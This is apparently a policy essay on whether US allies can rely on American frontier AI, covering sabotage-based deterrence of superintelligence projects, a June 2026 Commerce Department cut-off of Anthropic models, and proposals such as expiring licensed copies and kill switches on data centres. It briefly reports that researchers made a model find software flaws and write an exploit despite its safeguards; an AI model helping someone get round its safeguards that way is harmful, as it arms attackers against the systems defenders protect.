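In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon disagrees with the many leaders who, Lawfare reports, expect advanced AI to be militarily decisive. He argues that a state with much better AI would still have to destroy every enemy warhead or stop every one from arriving. Either task requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The enemy could also hide its weapons among decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet its arsenal makes an invasion far too dangerous.

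However, Fearon's argument is mainly reassuring for states that have nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against opponents without nuclear weapons, a group that includes South Korea, Japan and Germany. If a much stronger protector turned on these countries, they would have no arsenal of their own to fall back on. An ally could therefore have a new reason to acquire a bomb, to guard against its own protector, although no government has publicly given that reason.

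Other doubts apply to allies and enemies alike. A new weapon needs factories, trained crews and thousands of organisational decisions, and Fearon thinks managing these may matter more than having the idea first. Rehman adds that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. Stronger AI may shorten these delays, because it can also help with the factories and the planning. Delaney points out that followers may keep pace, especially if they steal the leader's model weights. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype about AI's effect on deterrence, particularly among people who work in AI.

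A state that could dominate its allies might still decide not to, because a conflict would divert resources and sacrifice trade. Delaney therefore distinguishes an advantage that ensures victory from one that lets a state win while giving up almost nothing. The United States buys ships and memory chips from South Korea, so coercing South Korea would put those supplies at risk. As long as that is true, pressure over prices, data or foreign policy is a more realistic danger than conquest, and such pressure doesn't require a decisive advantage.

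### Where sabotage between rivals leaves allies

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states could deter their rivals from seeking a decisive advantage through superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas this sabotage would come before the danger had fully materialised.

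Delaney reduces the proposal to three claims, taking China as the rival. The claims are that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it would act to prevent this, and that Washington would back down to avoid a world war. Delaney gives these probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, so the probability that all three hold is about 25 percent. China's possible actions range from cyberattacks and cut cables to missile strikes on data centres and nuclear detonations high above the United States.

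AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that neither country can reliably monitor the other's progress. Either might miss a breakthrough, or mistake routine work for a threat and attack needlessly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An invasion is easy to recognise, while a dangerous stage of AI research may not be. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by restating that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, so the aim should be to turn the impulse to sabotage into stable deterrence.

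Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is about rivals, but it would also affect allies. If it works, China's threat to sabotage American AI projects keeps the United States from gaining a decisive lead. China, which backs South Korea's main adversary, North Korea, would then be protecting South Korea from its own ally. South Korea would not have to contribute anything to this but would have no say over it, and the protection could disappear if the United States moved its AI research into hardened underground sites.

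If MAIM fails, allies could be among the first to suffer. A Chinese commander who wanted to slow American AI might prefer to hit a data centre or memory chip factory in South Korea rather than one on American soil, because that might carry less risk of all-out war. Hosting American data centres could therefore raise an ally's risk of entrapment, as hosting American bombs does.

A missile attack on South Korea would clearly fall under its defence treaty with the United States, but sabotage might not. Rehman notes that Washington has not publicly extended its nuclear umbrella even to its own private AI laboratories or computing infrastructure.

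### Private companies own the models

The American government owns its nuclear warheads, and the president can order their use, whereas companies own the frontier AI models. Washington can block foreign access to those models through export controls, but it has less power to ensure access. Rehman notes that in a war with China, Washington might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel companies to support the military, but a Korean hospital can't count on that law to keep its AI service running.

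An ally that relies on another country's AI needs both that country's government and the company that owns the AI to keep their word. If the ally puts the chance of each doing so at 90 percent, and their decisions are independent, its chance of keeping access is 81 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski think private ownership makes assurances even less credible than they were for GPS, because the companies also answer to shareholders and creditors. The companies depend heavily on investors' confidence, so one could fail or change owners.

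Private ownership also has advantages for an ally. Companies want foreign revenue, which gives them a reason to lobby against cut-offs. The ally can switch to another American supplier if one lets it down, although that doesn't help when the US government orders the cut-off.

### No test shows who has it

When the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted the evidence. Rehman expects nothing comparable to reveal the first superintelligence. Delaney doubts there is a single threshold to detect, because what matters is the size of the gap between countries.

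The Non-Proliferation Treaty would be hard to copy for AI because allies that signed it gave up something definite, and AI has no clear line to hold them to. Countries that could build a bomb quickly blur the nuclear line a little, but a country that has tested one has clearly crossed it. Korean companies already train AI models, and nobody could say which future model would break a promise not to build a dangerous one. Washington therefore can't easily offer an ally protection in return for such a promise. Without a clear line, the ally can gradually become more independent without an open break, but it may not be able to tell when its protector's lead has become a threat.

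### The frontier keeps moving

A nuclear bomb built decades ago can still destroy a city, while AI models become outdated quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. A promise to share one model would soon lose much of its value, so the protector has to renew the promise with every release and could hold something back each time.

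This problem becomes less severe as algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ally would need an eighth as much after two years to match today's models. They describe this trailing capability as "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something newer.

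The harm from abandonment would therefore come at a different speed. An ally that discovered in the first hours of a war that its nuclear protector would not act could do little about it. If access to American AI ended, an ally that held its own copy of a model would notice little in the first week and fall further behind each month, which would give it some time to find another supplier. Most allies only rent access, however, and would lose the model at once.

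## What did allies learn when Washington cut off its best AI models in June 2026?

Allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models, on the evening of 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check nationality, switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Washington had never done anything like this before, so the episode is the best evidence so far of how much an ally can count on access to American AI.

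### How allies got access in the first place

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-user scheme for Mythos, began in early April with about 50 organisations, which used an early version, Mythos Preview, on their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company announced the scheme's expansion to more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of them, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

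Anthropic chose these organisations itself after several weeks of work with the American government and others, looking for those whose software very many people depend on. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. An allied power company could therefore qualify even if its country's cyber agency did not. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that Washington and Anthropic at first let only a few countries, including Britain, evaluate Mythos.

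On 2 June President Trump also signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". RUSI points out that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so no ally can see the criteria. Taking part is voluntary, and the order gives foreign governments no role.

### The order of 12 June

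On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went to a few vetted Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release.

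Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it was complying but believed the order was a misunderstanding.

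Press accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. News Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, stated that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Both reporters had seen the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how both accounts can be right. Lutnick invoked a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching such services, so he identified the type of risk, but Anthropic found no details about it.

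It later emerged that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and the administration maintained that the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took a model away from allied defenders to block a capability that attackers could get elsewhere.

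An ally that had studied American export law would not have expected the cutoff. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 advising that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the order's legal grounds to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process before using its emerging-technology powers.

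### Americans first

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, allowed organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

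On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. Politico described the partners as approved American firms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

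The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. None of the conditions concerned an allied government, and no ally was promised notice of any future controls.

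The table shows who could use the two models after Anthropic switched them off.

| Period | Approved American organisations | Other Americans | Users in allied countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 June | Neither model | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 | Neither model | Neither model |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |

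### What the cut-off cost

The direct damage to allies was probably small. The two models had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a hospital system or a factory line around them. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept running. An ally can switch suppliers when Washington acts against one company, and in June switching would have covered most ordinary uses.

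Defenders looking for software flaws had more to lose. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Losing access for 19 days would use up roughly 5 to 10 percent of that head start, and allied organisations still waiting for Mythos 5 in July lost more. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the order had stopped the South Korean government and Korean companies from taking part in the project. That may have been a precaution, since the order named only the new models and Anthropic had said that its others were unaffected.

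The cut-off mattered mainly for what allies learned from it. Before June 2026, they could only guess whether Washington would interrupt access, how quickly, and whether it would warn them first.

### What allied governments said

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong", but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, a former central banker, compared the danger to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis. On that view, depending on too few suppliers would be a problem even if their governments were entirely friendly.

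The European Commission was more critical. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said emergency measures should not be "discriminatory against partners". He also said the order further illustrated why Europe needs technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The United Arab Emirates complained mainly about procedure. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

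South Korea's government said less than its commentators. On 14 June an official at the science ministry said it was still investigating the facts and discussing possible responses, and the ministry discussed the subject at a work meeting the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) wanted the country to hedge.

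The strongest reactions came from people without the power to change policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug infrastructure they control, and that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, called the cut-off a "wake-up call". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, described the order as another step towards making such cut-offs normal practice.

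### Talks about trusted partners

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Several delegations raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. They raised it mainly with Lutnick, who attended the opening dinner. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing diplomats who spoke to Reuters, reports that the partners could be countries or companies. The White House replied that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

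President Macron led further talks with leaders and AI executives on 17 June, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The National (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in the two sides' "mutual interest", and that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington. Diplomats expected the Europeans to avoid the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and focus on being accepted as trusted partners. RUSI finds that the leaders did not discuss the order and reached no conclusion.

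Nothing came of the "trusted partners" scheme that summer. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes it as an idea floated over dinner. Nine days after the summit lunch, Washington approved a list of trusted organisations for Mythos 5, but it had drawn up the list alone and filled it with American organisations.

The European Union had a better chance to bargain in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, because Washington wants European help in loosening China's hold on critical minerals. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his first request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, writes that Viola came home without even an informal guarantee.

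France had held up the EU's membership until it received informal guarantees that the bloc would not have to copy American restrictions on exporting chips and chip-making machines. In alliance terms, the Europeans got some protection against entrapment, since they could stay out of parts of America's technology conflict with China, but none against abandonment. That may be because Washington gave up little by promising not to demand matching restrictions, while promising access would have limited the power that Lutnick was reserving for himself in the same week.

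AI access barely featured at NATO's Ankara summit in July. An official told Politico beforehand that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to run cyber policy at NATO, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. A State Department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but the department did not send its cyber bureau, which was being reorganised. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over AI access.

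### What they did

Allies talked of independence, but few of their actions matched the talk. The EU joined Pax Silica within about two weeks of the cut-off. On 1 July Regnier said that the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was meanwhile using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. By 18 June, while its best models were still off, Anthropic had opened a Seoul office and added details of a memorandum of understanding with the South Korean government to the announcement. The EU and South Korean cases both fit Glenn Snyder's account of the alliance dilemma, in which an ally that fears abandonment moves closer to its protector.

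Several moves towards independence came at about the same time, but the cutoff is unlikely to have caused them. RUSI, writing in June, lists a newly announced European package on technological sovereignty and a new British industry coalition that plans its own frontier model. Governments and companies prepare such plans over months. Mistral, the leading French developer, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors four days after the order, but talks of that size usually take longer to arrange. The order may have helped these projects politically, and Reiners thinks it increased Europe's interest in them. He also reports that the EU and Canada have been looking for a partnership that would strengthen their bargaining power and let them explore alternatives to American AI. In none of these cases did a government change its spending because of the cutoff.

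NATO's largest known use of frontier AI also relies on American models. In March 2026 OpenAI was considering a contract to put its models on the alliance's unclassified networks, according to Cygnus (2026), in *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*. On 17 November OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was providing advanced cybersecurity models through NATO's communications agency. The alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the short pieces of text or code that a model reads or writes). EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) reports that the company also works with European and Ukrainian cyber agencies. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO staff built and ran AI agents with OpenAI's help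 in a November exercise.

The results look useful, though the published figures are limited. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the people responsible for the software confirmed 95 percent of the problems they assessed. That percentage excludes any warnings they had not yet examined. The token count is for a busy month, and much of it may come from reading the same code several times.

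In June, Matthew Ferren wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that allies would not adopt American models if Washington kept restricting them without warning or coordination. NATO's heavy use of American models five months later is some evidence against this, though NATO is a special case because the United States is its strongest member and the plan predates the cut-off. Ferren could still be right about a ministry choosing its next supplier. NATO's access is also at risk, because an order like that of 12 June, applied to OpenAI, would cover all of NATO's non-American staff unless Washington exempted them.

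### Coercion or a mistake?

RUSI draws the bleaker lesson that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. It sees the cutoff order and the June executive order as signs of a longer shift, in which officials decide who may use AI on national security grounds, with little public debate. Allies would then have to expect similar restrictions under any president. CIA director John Ratcliffe gave this view some support on 30 June, when he compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to those of nuclear weapons. An administration that thinks this way has reason to keep custody of its models, as it does of its nuclear bombs in Belgium.

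Reiners, writing in October, thinks European fears were exaggerated. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to an alleged security flaw and used export controls because it had no other tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than making some of its most profitable companies stop serving customers.

Much of the record supports him on motive. Washington asked the allies for nothing in June, and it lifted the order in return for promises from a company. The order also shut out Americans, which would make little sense if the aim was to put pressure on Berlin. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account, in which Anthropic was the target and foreign customers were harmed incidentally. Trump had called the company "radical left", and the Pentagon had blacklisted it for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic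 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That would explain why the order went to Anthropic alone. It fits less well with the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which affected a company on better terms with the White House.

Reiners's argument is weakest on the second letter. Haste can explain the letter of 12 June but not the one of 26 June, when officials had had two weeks to think and chose to restore access only to American organisations. His point about self-destruction applies to a blanket order, but an approved list avoids most of that harm. Washington could now leave every European ministry off a list while American customers carried on as before. Reiners does not think allies are being unreasonable. He says Washington demands loyalty to American technology while keeping the right to exploit its dominance, and he wants it to guarantee access.

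An ally can weigh these two letters using some invented numbers. Suppose it began June believing there was a 30 percent chance that Washington would use AI access to coerce its friends. It estimates that in a given year a coercive government would have a 5 percent chance of issuing a blanket order like the first one, since it would prefer a targeted threat, while a careless government would have a 10 percent chance. After 12 June, the ally's estimate that Washington is coercive should fall to 1.5 / (1.5 + 7), or about 18 percent. If a coercive government is twice as likely as a careless one to put Americans first, the second letter raises the estimate back to 30 percent. Twice is probably too high, because almost any government would restore its own power grid's defences first, so the ally should end the month slightly less worried about coercion than when it started.

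That does not make dependence safe. In the inequality used earlier, the ally's expected loss depends on r, the chance that the protector delivers, and a model cut off by mistake is as useless to the ally as one cut off deliberately. Motive still affects how much harm to expect, because a careless cut-off can come at any time and tends to end when someone fixes the error, while a coercive one would come during a quarrel and last until the ally gave way.

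Ukraine's Starlink outage in the autumn of 2026 would count as a second example only if the American government ordered it, because otherwise it would not be evidence of how Washington treats its allies. A technical fault would show the danger of relying on one supplier, much as Carney argued, and a decision by SpaceX, which owns the satellite network, would show the danger of private ownership.

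### Will, competence or consultation?

The June cutoff was a poor test of whether the United States would protect its allies, because nobody was attacking them at the time. But it did show that Washington puts its own users first. When officials could restore Mythos 5 to only some users, they started with American infrastructure, and allied power companies had to wait. Any ally should have expected that, and a president might make a similar choice in a nuclear crisis, but some allies may have hoped that the 2 June expansion of Glasswing had given them higher priority.

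The evidence on competence is worse. According to the person close to Anthropic, the government approved a model and recalled it within three days. The recall relied on a legal theory that contradicted the government's own published advice, and the company could not cut off foreigners as required without cutting off Americans too. Allies can expect the government's competence to improve with practice, since officials and companies have begun to work out procedures for testing models before release.

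Allies have the most reason to doubt that Washington will consult them. The South Korean ministry was still establishing the facts two days after the order, which suggests that nobody in Washington had warned a treaty ally. The promises of nuclear consultation in the Athens guidelines and the Washington Declaration allow for a president who has only minutes to decide, but Lutnick had two weeks before his second letter. He spent part of that time at the G7 with the allies' leaders and could have discussed with them who should be on the list. They raised the subject with him, to no visible effect.

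More precise cutoffs could make the allies' position worse. In June, American customers lost access too. One customer sued, members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department, and security executives at firms such as Nvidia and Adobe signed an open letter. That pressure may have helped to bring the models back within three weeks. The shared loss worked a little like the American garrison in West Berlin, which meant that an attack on the city would also hit Americans. Once Anthropic and OpenAI can screen users by nationality, Washington will be able to cut off foreigners alone, and fewer Americans will have a reason to complain.

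## What would make an AI protector's promise credible?

An ally that wants to keep relying on American AI after the June cut-off needs a commitment that Washington would be worse off for breaking or could not take back. Researchers and officials have suggested several, from a right to advance warning to a switch that would let allies disable American data centres. They differ mainly in what an ally would still have if Washington changed its mind.

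### A standing allied body

A permanent group could discuss access to AI models and plan for AI-enabled attacks, as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the US-South Korean Nuclear Consultative Group do for nuclear weapons. Two published proposals come close to this. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, wants the United States to build a defensive agenda for frontier AI and bring allies into it through overlapping circles of cooperation. In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, Ariga (2026) suggests using the Pax Silica initiative for common testing standards and for joint exercises to find weaknesses in AI systems.

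Suppose the Commerce Department wants to suspend a model because someone has bypassed its safeguards. Commerce officials in such a group would have to tell allied governments why, and would hear which hospitals and power companies depended on the model. The AI company would also need a seat, because it knows its customers and would have to carry out the suspension. The allies would gain a warning and a chance to object, but neither positive nor negative control.

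A promise to consult could be firmer than in the nuclear case, because cutting off an ally's AI access would rarely be as urgent as a nuclear launch. An agreement could require, say, 72 hours' notice unless someone was stealing the model's weights at that moment. But Washington would decide what counted as an emergency, and it could meet the agreement's terms without consulting seriously, by sending junior officials with nothing substantive to say.

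Britain learned in the autumn how little protection an informal arrangement gives. Its AI Security Institute is a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did, because the companies are American. By 11 October the White House had reversed course, according to a Telegraph report cited by Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. A standing body of allies would not have given Britain a veto, but Washington would have had to explain the change to its members, which is harder than asking two companies to hold their models back.

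### Guarantees in law

Washington could write allied access into its own rules through a licence exception, which lets companies serve named countries without asking permission each time. A similar rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It gave eighteen allies essentially unrestricted access to the chips. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later, before its main requirements took effect. The withdrawal cut nobody off, but the eighteen allies lost their written guarantee through no fault of their own. Poland, a NATO member, was never in the top tier, and a later Carnegie Endowment article recommended that any replacement treat the country better.

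An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a regulation because a president could not repeal it alone. However, Congress often lets presidents waive such limits for national security.

The "trusted partners" scheme that leaders discussed at the G7 would be weaker than either. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States could grant or remove access at will, leaving allies to compete for a place on the list. American companies already face something similar. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes firms competing for places in a programme whose workings outsiders cannot see.

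A guarantee would be more valuable if the protector had to give notice before ending access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the same period would suit AI because the best downloadable model trails the private frontier by about three months. By the time access ended, an ally with enough chips could run a downloadable model about as good as the one it had when the notice arrived.

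Anton Leicht, who writes on AI and middle powers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that allies should ask for access to frontier AI at least equal to what the American commercial market gets. Parity would recreate the shared loss that helped allies in June. Washington could get round it by giving allies a worse service instead of cutting them off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* raises the prospect of weaker versions for some countries, and a user in Seoul might take months to notice that their model was worse than the one in Ohio. A parity clause would need to cover what the model can do and let allied testers compare the two versions.

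Allies can also sign contracts with the companies. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks ordinary subscriptions give customers few enforceable rights. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers that would cover both ministries and private firms. Competition among suppliers protects an ally against price rises, but it helps less against throttling, because a supplier can always claim it has no spare computing power. It does almost nothing against an order from Washington, since no Korean court can make an American company break American law.

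### Where the model runs

An ally could keep more of its access to a protector's AI if the model ran on the ally's own soil. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos on 2 June and lost it ten days later. They also note that the ability to find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so a protector would want technical controls on any copy it let out of the country.

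Under remote access, the usual arrangement, the model stays on the company's servers. Under hosted access, the company runs the model in a data centre on the ally's territory. Leicht recommends a high-security version of hosted access for national security work.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sending the weights securely to licensed companies or agencies in each allied country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched fuel to power stations under inspection. The protector could make each copy an expiring one by requiring it to run on chips that stop unless the protector renews a licence every month. The renewal would serve the same purpose as the coded locks on American bombs in Belgium.

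A permanent copy of the model is not renewed in this way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes proposed AI chips with a sealed security processor that enforces agreed rules on whatever the chip runs. These chips would prevent the ally from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. They would also prevent the protector from retracting the model, and would let the ally use it in private.

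An ally could also hold the full weights with no lock, though this is currently realistic only for models below the frontier. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends offering downloadable American models to countries that worry about sovereignty and selling trusted markets access to closed frontier models.

Suppose that South Korea's grid operator uses the newest American model to look for flaws in its own software, and on 1 March Washington orders every American company to stop serving the country. The table shows what the operator still has.

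| Version | After one hour | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | No American model | A downloadable model, if it can find the chips | A newer downloadable model |
| Hosted access | No American model, but a data centre full of chips on Korean soil | A downloadable model running there, if Seoul takes over the building | A newer downloadable model on ageing chips |
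| Expiring copy, renewed monthly | The newest model | The licence has lapsed | A newer downloadable model |
| Permanent copy | The newest model | The same model, with its original safeguards | A year-old model |
| Full weights | The newest model | The same model, which Korea can retrain | A year-old model with Korean improvements |

The permanent copy looks much better than the expiring one, but its advantage fades within the year. If downloadable models stay three months behind, by June anyone could download something about as good as the copy in Seoul. For hacking ability, where the gap is six or seven months, that would happen in September or October. A permanent copy therefore helps an ally through the most dangerous months. It would be far more useful if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, which Leicht considers possible.

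A longer licence could provide much of the same bridge. With a six-month term, an order that came at a random moment would leave the ally three months on average, which Washington could not shorten. But a calculating government would wait until the licence was about to expire, so overlapping licences for several copies would be safer.

An ally with a permanent copy or the full weights could use the model without the protector's permission (positive control), and the protector would give up the power to block its use (negative control), which it keeps over its bombs in Europe. Washington might accept this for a model that only repairs software, but is unlikely to for its strongest one. It could still renege by withholding the next version. Ariga points to the F-35, which allies own but cannot keep ready for combat without American software and data. Some European operators fear that the United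 States could ground their jets by withholding updates. Britain's Trident missiles are a more reassuring precedent, since Britain can fire these American-made weapons without American permission.

### Chips in return for access

Allies could also make sure the United States would lose something by cutting them off. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that if Washington withholds its best AI, allies will get access only by being both indispensable and trustworthy, like the NATO countries that host nuclear weapons. They would have to guard model weights, enforce export laws, and supply something the United States needs.

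Allies do supply things that could give them leverage. According to Chatham House, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, summarises a wider coalition that Judith Dada sketched in *The Economist* after the June cut-off. It would combine ASML with South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. Each is fragile as leverage alone, and guywj thinks the coalition would be politically difficult to build. In Leicht's gentler version, allies would build data centres for American companies that are short of computing power and ask for guaranteed access in return.

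Tom Davidson of Forethought writes that the threat behind such bargains requires middle powers to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if Washington refuses to share its frontier AI. He admits that politicians are nowhere near considering this. For South Korea, it would mean turning to North Korea's main backer.

The allies' leverage has other weaknesses. Brookings notes that American export rules reach some equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington can forbid some of the sales to China that allies might threaten to make. Belfield adds that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence. If Seoul withheld memory chips, Washington could respond by raising the future of its 28,500 troops in South Korea. An ally's dependence on American nuclear protection therefore limits its leverage over American AI protection.

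An embargo would also hurt the protector more slowly than a cut-off would hurt its allies. If American computing power doubled every year and allies halted its entire supply of new chips on the day Washington cut them off, the United States would have about 29 percent less computing power than expected after six months, even without a stockpile. The allies would have lost access to the models in the first hour. An embargo might deter a permanent cut-off, but it could hardly have mattered in June, when access returned after 19 days.

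### A switch on American data centres

Davidson worries that Washington might honour a chips-for-access deal only until it had superintelligence and no longer needed allied chips. One proposed remedy, which Davidson credits to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is to give allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. A related idea is to put the centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

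This arrangement would reverse nuclear sharing, because the allies could block the use of their protector's most valuable capability. Washington never gave an ally a veto over American nuclear weapons, so it is very unlikely to give one over computers that its own hospitals also use.

Giving allies a switch to destroy the data centres might be dangerous even if Washington agreed. A hostile government could steal the switch, or an ally could mistake a technical fault for a betrayal. If each of ten allies had a 1 percent chance a year of triggering it wrongly, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 10 percent a year. The threat would also be hard to believe. Once an ally had lost access, destroying the data centres would not restore it, and the ally would have attacked the country that defends it. Allies would have to convince Washington that they would carry out a ruinous threat,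 which is the same problem Washington has with its own nuclear promise.

Aarne and Petrie describe a less violent version, in which the security processors in each bloc's chips need regular operating licences from the other bloc. Either side could switch off much of the other's AI computing and restore it if the alarm proved false. They do not expect states to use this veto often. It is meant to give the side that is behind a way to ask the leader to slow down or share.

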